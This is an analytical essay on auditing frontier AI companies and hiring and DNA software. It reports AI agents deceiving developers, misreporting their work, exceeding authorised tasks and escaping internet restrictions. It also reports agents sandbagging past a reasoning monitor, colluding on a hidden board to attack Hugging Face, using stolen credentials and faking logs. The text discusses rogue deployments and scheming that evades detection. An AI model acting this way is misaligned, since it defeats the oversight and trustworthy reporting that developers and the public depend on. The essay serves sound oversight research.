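> We tested version 4 of the chatbot in June, with the filter settings listed in the annex. In our opinion, at most 1% of requests that the policy defines as harmful get past the chatbot's safeguards. This finding lapses on 31 December, or earlier if the developer changes the model, loosens a filter or connects a new tool, or if someone publishes a way past the safeguards that the developer does not block within a week.

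The auditor has to choose expiry conditions that someone can observe. Outsiders can see a published jailbreak, but the developer may be the only one who knows that it has loosened a filter. The contract should therefore oblige the developer to report such changes, or give the auditor automatic access to the settings. Otherwise a company could keep a finding on its website without outsiders knowing that it had expired. The expiry date covers changes that nobody thought to list.

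Brundage and colleagues would base the type of review on how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, in depth at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor the things that change daily. AISI suggests similar triggers. It would test again when a model exceeds the previous state of the art, in training or in use, and after a significant change such as web search, a longer context window (the amount of text the model can consider at once) or a service that lets customers retrain the model. AISI also counts outside developments, such as the release of a better tool for running agents, because they may make a model more capable even if its developer has changed nothing.

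The evidence behind a finding can change too. OpenAI revised Astra's system card on three dates in the 26 days after release. On 9 September it clarified how its alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as people intend, related to the model's training. It added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions, which a configuration mistake had affected. An auditor who had relied on those scores would have needed to recalculate and decide whether the difference was material. The contract should require the developer to tell the auditor about corrections as well as product changes.

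Monitoring software can raise an alarm much faster than a new audit could. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September, when an OpenAI research model in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. A finding that relies on monitoring should cover the response as well as the alert, since an agent can do a lot of damage in that time.

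Monitors can also miss things. For the system card, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge without being detected. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught under 11% of the questions Astra failed on purpose, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that it breaks security restrictions less often than its predecessor. But the result shows a monitor that worked on one model may fail on the next. An auditor could check that a monitor still works by periodically planting known failures in the monitored traffic, and withdraw the finding if the monitor catches too few.

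### Three views of timing and one shelved model

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the company did not identify. Neither account mentions an outside evaluator. An October release would have come four to eight weeks after GPT-6 Astra,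 so an outside auditor would have had little time to evaluate the model.

The case fits the Frontier Model Forum's position better than any other. The Forum holds that outside assessments can complement a developer's own safety work but not replace it, and that developers should involve outsiders when, and in as much depth as, is most likely to produce useful results. Internal staff know the model best and can start testing as soon as a version exists. In this case they found a problem, and the company acted on it before any customer used the model. The Forum's report leaves out compliance assessments, however, so its position doesn't settle how auditors should reach a compliance finding.

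However, one shelved model doesn't show how often internal testing works. The public learns when OpenAI holds a model back, but may not learn that a model it released should have been held back. OpenAI also made this decision during a summer of incidents involving its agents, when it had strong reasons to be careful. An outside auditor could have established what the bar was, whether OpenAI had set it before seeing the results, and whether earlier models had to meet it. Without the names of the two evaluations, outsiders can't check any of this.

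Another approach is to release first and audit continuously. Real users send requests that testers don't think of, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that people may discover the most dangerous attacks only after deployment. Auditors would also have as much time as they needed. This could suit a chatbot whose mistakes are minor and easy to correct. It would have worked badly for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI designed to carry out long tasks with little supervision. A customer can't always undo what an agent did without permission, and inaccurate reports from the model would have made the harm harder to notice. Continuous auditing might have found the same faults, but only after customers had been exposed to them. A limited release would have affected fewer people, but OpenAI already knew enough to avoid the risk altogether.

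Apollo Research argues that testing the final version is not enough to detect scheming, which it defines as an AI covertly pursuing misaligned goals while concealing its intentions or abilities from its developers. A scheming model escapes detection if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and nobody understands its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. The tendency to scheme might be visible at an early checkpoint, and further training might then hide it before the final one. Apollo Research says it is very uncertain about this and that scheming might be undetectable throughout training. It also plans to carry out these assessments itself.

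Ordinary tests revealed GPT-6.1 Astra's misbehaviour, so it is not an example of the hidden faults Apollo Research fears. By Apollo Research's own reasoning, examining a model before release is enough to catch a fault like that. The case doesn't refute the argument, though, because a model that successfully hid its faults would have passed the same tests, and OpenAI would have had no reason to shelve it.

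The internet incident on 20 September supports a different argument for early audits. The model involved, which was not GPT-6.1 Astra, was still in training, so even a perfect audit timed for public release would have come too late to prevent the incident. Brundage and colleagues also point out that a model can cause harm without ever reaching customers. OpenAI has already moved one of its own checks earlier, requiring Astra to pass alignment evaluations and go through an initial period of restricted use before staff could use it as a coding agent. An auditor could treat first internal use as a release with its own criteria, such as whether those evaluations took place and whether anyone had the authority to stop the model.

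OpenAI's current work on GPT-6.1 Astra will affect the value of any later audit. Jain described a trade-off between making the model more persistent on difficult tasks and keeping it within its authority. If OpenAI retrains the model until it passes the two evaluations it failed, the model may have learned to stay within its authority in general, or only in situations that resemble those evaluations. An auditor would learn from Apollo Research's process review how many times OpenAI had adjusted the training and in response to which results. The auditor would also need tests that OpenAI had not used. SecureBio keeps a private set of tasks for this purpose and regularly checks whether models score differently on it than on the tasks it shares.

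## Reviews inside AI companies and what they may publish

Outsiders can examine a developer's training logs, internal messages and unreleased models only if the developer lets them, and developers attach terms to that access. Since October 2025, METR and a few other organisations have reviewed AI companies using non-public evidence. Most of these reviews are not strictly audits, because the reviewers judged an argument or reconstructed an event without a fixed criterion for passing or failing the company. But an auditor would need the same kind of evidence and would face similar terms.

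### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to cause particular kinds of catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with a review by its own staff and another by METR. METR (2025) read drafts with and without redactions, received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. It warned that its practices at the time would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review, which fits the lowest of the AI Assurance Levels.

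In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. This time it saw five passages left out of the public version and a draft of an internal review, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR's next review, in May, was of Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models pose a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the claim was probably true but that Anthropic had not shown it. Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for those tests to rule anything out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest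 answer respondents could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

METR pointed out that someone who ticked that box might have meant anything from 0% to 50%. Even if all 16 respondents had ticked it, the survey could not have established that the risk was very low, just as 200 clean tests can't establish a failure rate of 1% or less. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting staff enter any percentage.

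Five of the 16 participants did not tick the lowest box at first. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR rated this a significant issue and proposed saying that one participant gave no direct answer and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up. It also worried that staff might feel pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation. METR had no reason to think this had happened, but had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

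METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but called the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this". On that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of its own evaluations and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. The evidence from public use could not have existed on release day. An auditor who presumed non-compliance and had only Anthropic's report could not have passed this claim in time for the release.

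METR graded the reasoning behind each major claim, the adequacy of the information and its own agreement with the claim, whereas an accountant would give a level of assurance. It was uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low, because a model that ran every experiment while people chose the research direction could still speed up progress a great deal. The grades show readers which step of the argument was weak, but they do not include a probability that METR was wrong.

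The review ran from 6 March to 27 April, and METR published it on 8 May in two versions. The first covers the report as it stood, and the second assumes that Anthropic would make certain corrections. METR recommends that readers use the first. A reader who saw only the corrected report would not learn that the original had miscounted a missing answer.

METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, saying that it lacked the expertise. SecureBio published a pilot review of that report, and by October it was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's next report, published in August. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) lists the August report's other two subjects as misalignment in high-stakes settings and automated research. METR published its reviews of those on 20 October and 5 November, two to three months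 after the report came out. It makes sense to use specialists for such different subjects, but as a result no single reviewer has judged all three chapters together.

### Four companies in one report

METR's reviews of Anthropic assessed arguments the company had written. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR chose the question itself, asking whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and keep it going despite attempts to stop it.

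Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

The first half of that conclusion is plausible if an agent shows the necessary skills and a willingness to break rules. The second, reassuring half depends on METR having drawn out the models' full abilities. METR also expected the possible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, so by the time it published the report in May, readers could not safely rely on the second half when deciding how far to trust a newer model.

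METR calls the exercise a pilot that was not designed to provide robust accountability. Any company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also avoided inviting obvious safety comparisons between the companies, so the report is little help in deciding whether one meets a standard that another fails.

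### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July. The researchers agreed to answer seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned, whether they cooperated and whether they hid what they did. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope.

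In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's automated scorer worked.

OpenAI at first planned for the researchers to spend two days on its premises. They had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their first draft, the researchers raised questions about how OpenAI had built this set, and in their second they noted that it was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back after each draft, for six days in all. On the last visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts found by a simple search for use of the message board. With some overlap, this brought the total to about 1,300.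 The researchers say the extra visits led them to expand and revise the report significantly.

They then checked whether the transcripts were complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, looked for the action that had produced each one, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant board activity. By the rule of three, even if they had traced all 100, up to about 3% of the activity could have come from agents they had never seen. An auditor could check a company's testing logs the same way, by drawing a random sample from a source the company did not prepare for the audit and seeing whether the logs account for it.

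The researchers could not read all 1,300 transcripts, most of which were very long, often many millions of tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even if the transcripts had averaged only a million tokens each, one person would have needed more than 30 years of full-time work to read them. So the researchers delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages.

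These agents made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while making a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analyzing agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent under study had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under an innocent-sounding description, and the analyzing agent did not clearly describe this as malicious and deceptive.

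GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The researchers noticed no case of it lying to them but could not rule this out. Using a model from another developer would have partly avoided this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would then have had to let a competitor's model process its confidential transcripts. The reviewers could also have measured how often their analysis agents missed known misconduct.

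The agents under investigation had also interfered with the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked records of actions. All the fakes the researchers found were small, obvious experiments, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. They called their answers preliminary and said they were less confident than they would be about a simpler incident.

In July, METR had called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Wijk and colleagues could do neither for the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. Their scope also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, so they could describe what the agents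 did much better than they could explain why a model had become willing to do it.

### Moving evaluators into the company

Embedded evaluators stay longer and have access closer to an employee's. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, they still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

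Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights after its current review. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. Those in the top tier, which includes METR, have similar publication rights and much deeper access.

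OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will assess OpenAI's monitoring and look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

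Apollo Research has the task most like an audit. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's announcement, which lists four claims for the team to assess. In plainer words, they are:

1. OpenAI's training gave models no reason to turn to subversion.
2. Tough tests and deliberate attacks fail to provoke it.
3. No model has tried it while in use inside the company.
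4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

Subversion here means covertly working against the developer's intentions. Clean transcripts can't prove any of the first three claims, but Apollo Research can assess how hard it looked and how likely it was to find an example if there was one. For the third claim, that likelihood depends heavily on the fourth, because if a model can subvert its developers without revealing it in its reasoning, a log with no flagged attempts is weak evidence that there were none. OpenAI's monitoring has also had weaknesses. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new vulnerabilities.

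OpenAI will give Apollo Research "selected" models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, and records of changes made during training. If OpenAI selects the checkpoints, a finding on the first claim covers those checkpoints, but it covers the training between them only as far as the records are complete. Apollo Research plans to list the questions it could not assess, which would let readers see such gaps.

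### What readers get to see

An evaluator with excellent access may still have to leave out the evidence that would convince a reader. Publication terms have varied widely, even between reviews by the same organisation.

| Review | The company's power over publication | What the reviewer can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the post | That approval was necessary |
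| METR on automated research, May 2026 | Anthropic could veto the review or redact it | Whether Anthropic redacted anything (it did not) |
| METR's four-company report, May 2026 | No approval of the text, but companies could redact, or withdraw silently | Redactions that METR judged highly relevant |
| Wijk and colleagues, August 2026 | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | The scope and terms, and whether important redactions remained unexplained |
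| Anthropic's lowest tier | Anthropic must approve publication | What Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic's upper tiers | Narrowly defined redactions | Objections to a redaction, without the content |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Redaction of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions and refused attestations limit the conclusions |

Redactions matter most when they remove the evidence for a finding. Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI a private report with over 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty extracts, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. Readers can check the researchers' interpretation against a quoted extract, but a paraphrase already contains that interpretation. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The researchers noted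 where this happened, so readers at least know the explanation is incomplete.

In the four-company report, METR disclosed only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says companies also removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and the text does not note these removals. A reader might have found one of those details more important than METR did. Marking every redaction and stating what kind of information is missing would be better, and would burden the company very little.

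The right to dispute redactions also helps, because a company that hides an embarrassing fact by calling it a trade secret risks a public argument. But this works only if the evaluator is willing to use the right. METR acknowledges that it set a fairly high bar for pushing back on redactions in the four-company report because it wanted to keep good relationships with the companies.

Apollo Research also can't publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

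Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that managers saw a worrying test result and ignored it. Apollo could publish this if it found emails that showed it. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, readers would learn that some statement lacked an attestation, but probably not what the engineer had said.

Requiring confirmation is reasonable because employees can be mistaken or hold grudges, and a careful auditor would look for records anyway. But a company will more readily attest to statements that reflect well on it, so published testimony will tend to be favourable. Asking for an attestation may also reveal who spoke. When a criterion concerns what managers knew, interviews may be the only evidence, and this rule could prevent Apollo Research from publishing its best reason for a finding of non-compliance.

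METR published its proposals on 14 October, a day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* divides the work into assessing misaligned behaviour, whether a company's internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. For independent experiments, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying the same questions would have.

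Anthropic's terms for METR come fairly close. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. METR has said its report will openly describe its scope and access. The ban on model architecture could still matter if a finding depends on how Anthropic built the model.

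Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright, reports that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo Research can interview and must approve the researchers Transluce can speak to. Engineers chosen by the company are less likely to bring up problems it would prefer to keep quiet. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

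### Objections and the companies' replies

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge of embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomes the November agreements and the choice of assessors but concludes that they don't meet Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six AI companies signed in September, and did not mention the promise. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, with access based on what each evaluation needs. That could be reasonable for a narrow question, but evaluators often discover what they need only after looking around.

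The companies have also tried to control what evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Both had publicly endorsed independent publication the month before. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms while they established a working relationship. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

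Both companies fear that evaluators will take trade secrets to rivals. The fear has some basis, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models, though it believes no sensitive information was exposed. One proposal was to have company employees watch embedded teams as they work, but this would make private interviews impossible. Another was to stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would cause fewer problems if it applied to individuals, because a ban on whole organisations would quickly use up the small supply of qualified evaluators.

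Payment is the most familiar threat to an auditor's independence. METR takes no payment for its assessments and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It accepts free access and computing credits, and Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth in six days. METR couldn't spend these on anything else, but its work would be much harder if a company withdrew them. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports and worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, so METR has published no such report on an American company's model without that company's cooperation.

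Goodfire has a different conflict of interest. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve the models, and Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined, which suggests it values its independence. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire would be badly placed to give a compliance finding on a training run it had helped debug. Arthur Andersen was in a similar position when it checked arrangements it had helped Enron design.

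An unpaid evaluator can still become too close to a company, because it needs to be invited back. METR is unusually candid about this. In the four-company report, it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Wijk and colleagues say they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement while drafting and editing. In both cases the reviewers stand by their conclusions.

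The May review of Anthropic's report is evidence that METR does not simply please its hosts. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and Anthropic, which could have vetoed the review, let METR publish it without redactions. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly throughout the process that the review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. The silent exit in the four-company report lacked this protection.

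The objection to the size of the teams is harder to answer. In comments that Global Security Mag collected, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. Anthropic compares its arrangement to resident bank examiners, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and a process developed over decades. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, by contrast, called the arrangement the oversight people had been asking for.

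Six people could probably settle a narrow claim, such as whether staff ran a required test before release. They could not support a finding that nothing in the company breaks its safety policy, because they would not examine most of the company's work. Krell calls the result of such thin coverage "sampling error dressed up as assurance". The team can reduce that error by choosing some of its documents and interviewees at random, and by reporting how much it examined. Apollo Research cannot choose interviewees at random, because OpenAI controls whom it interviews.

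## How standards shaped audits of hiring tools and DNA software

An auditor with free access to a company and full rights to publish can still miss a serious problem if the audit standard focuses on something else. To check for this, researchers have collected audits done under two standards and compared them with each standard's purpose. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. ASB 018 is an American standard for validating software that interprets DNA evidence, and at least one court has treated compliance with it as a reason to admit that evidence.

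### The impact ratio and what it leaves out

Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor mainly calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The ratio is the share of a group that the tool selects, divided by the share for the group with the highest share selected. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the ratio with a tool that screens 100 men and 100 women.

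| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.80 |

U.S. federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice harms a group, although they describe this "four-fifths rule" as a rule of thumb and not the legal test. New York City's Local Law 144 sets no threshold, and an employer can keep using a tool even if the auditor reports a ratio of 0.3. The city's guidance confirms that employers need not act on the outcome, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

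Without a pass mark, the auditor has nothing to judge the ratio against, so the audit ends in a disclosure instead of a finding. Lam and colleagues, who worked at BABL AI, a firm that performs these audits, think an audit should end in a definite outcome, so the criteria they wrote for this law concern how the company assessed its tool for disparate impact, the legal term for a practice that disadvantages a group regardless of intent. A company whose tool has a large disparity can meet these criteria by measuring it correctly, but many readers would take "passed a bias audit" to mean that the tool is fair.

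The auditor doesn't have to check anything else about the tool, including whether it picks people who can do the job. A tool that chose applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 for any large group. The law also leaves out age, disability and pregnancy, and auditors can omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. As a result, the published audits often give no ratio for Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders, American Indians or Alaska Natives.

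Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor reports the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure, like the comparison of average scores that the city first proposed, can't reliably detect bias because it misses differences elsewhere in the range. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio between the two groups' rates is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 18 of them are men, women get interviews at a ninth of the men's rate, a disparity that an auditor following the rule exactly could miss.

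Filippi and colleagues worked at Holistic AI, another firm that performs the audits, so auditors know about the weakness. But an employer that needs only the required figures has little reason to pay for more. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* how their company, Eticas.ai, tailored its existing, broader method for auditing bias to the law's requirements.

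### What "statistically significant" governs

Auditors normally have to use historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real candidates. The city's rule allows other data, which it calls test data, "if insufficient historical data is available to conduct a statistically significant bias audit". This wording determines when an auditor may replace real records. It doesn't require the audit to show a significant difference between groups, or the lack of one. Cen and Alur read it more broadly, as a requirement that the audit itself be statistically significant, and they criticise the city for leaving key elements of that requirement unclear.

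Their main objection applies on either reading. A statistical test can overturn a presumption but not confirm it, so an auditor who presumes that a tool treats groups alike can never obtain a statistically significant finding that it complies. Taken literally, the rule would therefore almost never count an even-handed tool's historical data as "sufficient", and the employer using it could always switch to test data. But an employer whose biased tool had thousands of applicants would have to use the tool's real records.

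A more sensible reading is that the auditor needs enough data to detect a gap if one exists. With 100 men and 100 women, a tool that selects both at the same rate would show a gap of ten points or more by chance about 18% of the time. With 1,000 of each, it would do so less than once in 100,000 audits. The impact ratio in the table would be 0.80 at either sample size, and the required figures include no measure of uncertainty.

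An auditor could instead presume bias and look for evidence against it. To show with 95% confidence that women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's, the auditor would need roughly 110 applicants of each sex if half of each group advanced, or roughly 2,100 of each if only 5% did. The rule lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool, which would help them reach such numbers. But employers set different cut-off scores, and Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data in a posted audit, if any, came from the employer that posted it.

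Gerchick and colleagues gathered all the audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Three quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the rest were unclear. Some of the test data couldn't be used to learn anything about the tool. One auditor filled in applicants' scores with a random number generator. In another case, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

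Historical data was also incomplete, because employers often don't know an applicant's race or sex. The rule forbids auditors from inferring it, so these applicants are left out of the ratios. This happened in 83% of the audits. In the table's example, suppose that 20 more applicants had not stated their sex. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120 and their impact ratio 0.67. If all 20 were women whom it selected, the ratio would be 1.00. Gerchick and colleagues ran this calculation on the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, where all the missing people belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing people had the same mix as everyone else, 28% could still have been below 0.8.

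Some auditors and vendors nevertheless drew sweeping conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured no biases influenced its screening. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### Who decides whether the law covers a tool

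Local Law 144 applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Under the detailed rule written and enforced by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), a tool qualifies if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people.

Suppose one employer gives a tool's score 34% of the weight in its decision and gives two other criteria 33% each. The law covers that tool. A second employer gives the same tool's score 45% and an interview 55%. The score now has more influence, but the law doesn't cover the tool as long as the employer never uses the score to overrule the interviewer.

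Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision. The city first proposed covering most automated hiring tools, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). Ben Fichter, whose firm ConductorAI audits such tools, said many employers argue that their tool is exempt because it doesn't entirely replace human decisions. They are wrong, because the law also covers a tool that outweighs every other criterion, but an employer that believes its tool is exempt will not commission an audit.

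For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits as job seekers would, about five months after the law took effect. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The remaining employers may have broken the law, or they may have used no such tool, judged theirs exempt, sent the notice by email, or posted the audit where the students didn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders can count only the employers that demonstrably comply.

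Employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them. A low published ratio could attract a discrimination claim, while the penalty for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and note that discrimination cases can cost far more. They suggest that employers' discretion may explain why nearly all the audits they found had ratios above 0.8. In the later and larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are compatible because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios.

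The city's own officials also struggled to identify breaches. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. He found enforcement "ineffective", partly because the agency's compliance reviews were inaccurate, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among 32 companies, the DCWP had found one case of non-compliance, and the comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases that it had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The difference could be due to careless reviewing, or to a law that leaves so much to the judgement of the person applying it. The comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the agency had particular trouble when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted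 an audit, which are cases where the employer has decided for itself whether the law applies.

The DCWP agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. By November 2026 it had a new commissioner and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a law firm's survey of the agency's recent work, still describes the audit requirement in its original terms and mentions no penalty under it. The added staff may find more employers that failed to publish a required audit, but they can't fail a tool for its impact ratio because the law sets no minimum ratio.

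Other laws are starting to attach consequences to low impact ratios. In December 2025 New York State amended its Human Rights Law to state expressly that an employment practice can be discriminatory because of its effect alone. Since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, as National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports. A New York employer with a ratio of 0.3 could therefore comply with Local Law 144 and still give a rejected applicant useful evidence for a claim under state law.

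### Five audits of DNA software

Crime laboratories often recover DNA from several people mixed together in one sample. Software can compare the sample with a suspect's profile and produce a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the sample fits the theory that the suspect contributed than the theory that someone else did. The leading program, STRmix, has been used in over 690,000 cases worldwide, according to its makers. An analyst must first estimate how many people contributed to the mixture, and a wrong estimate can greatly change the result.

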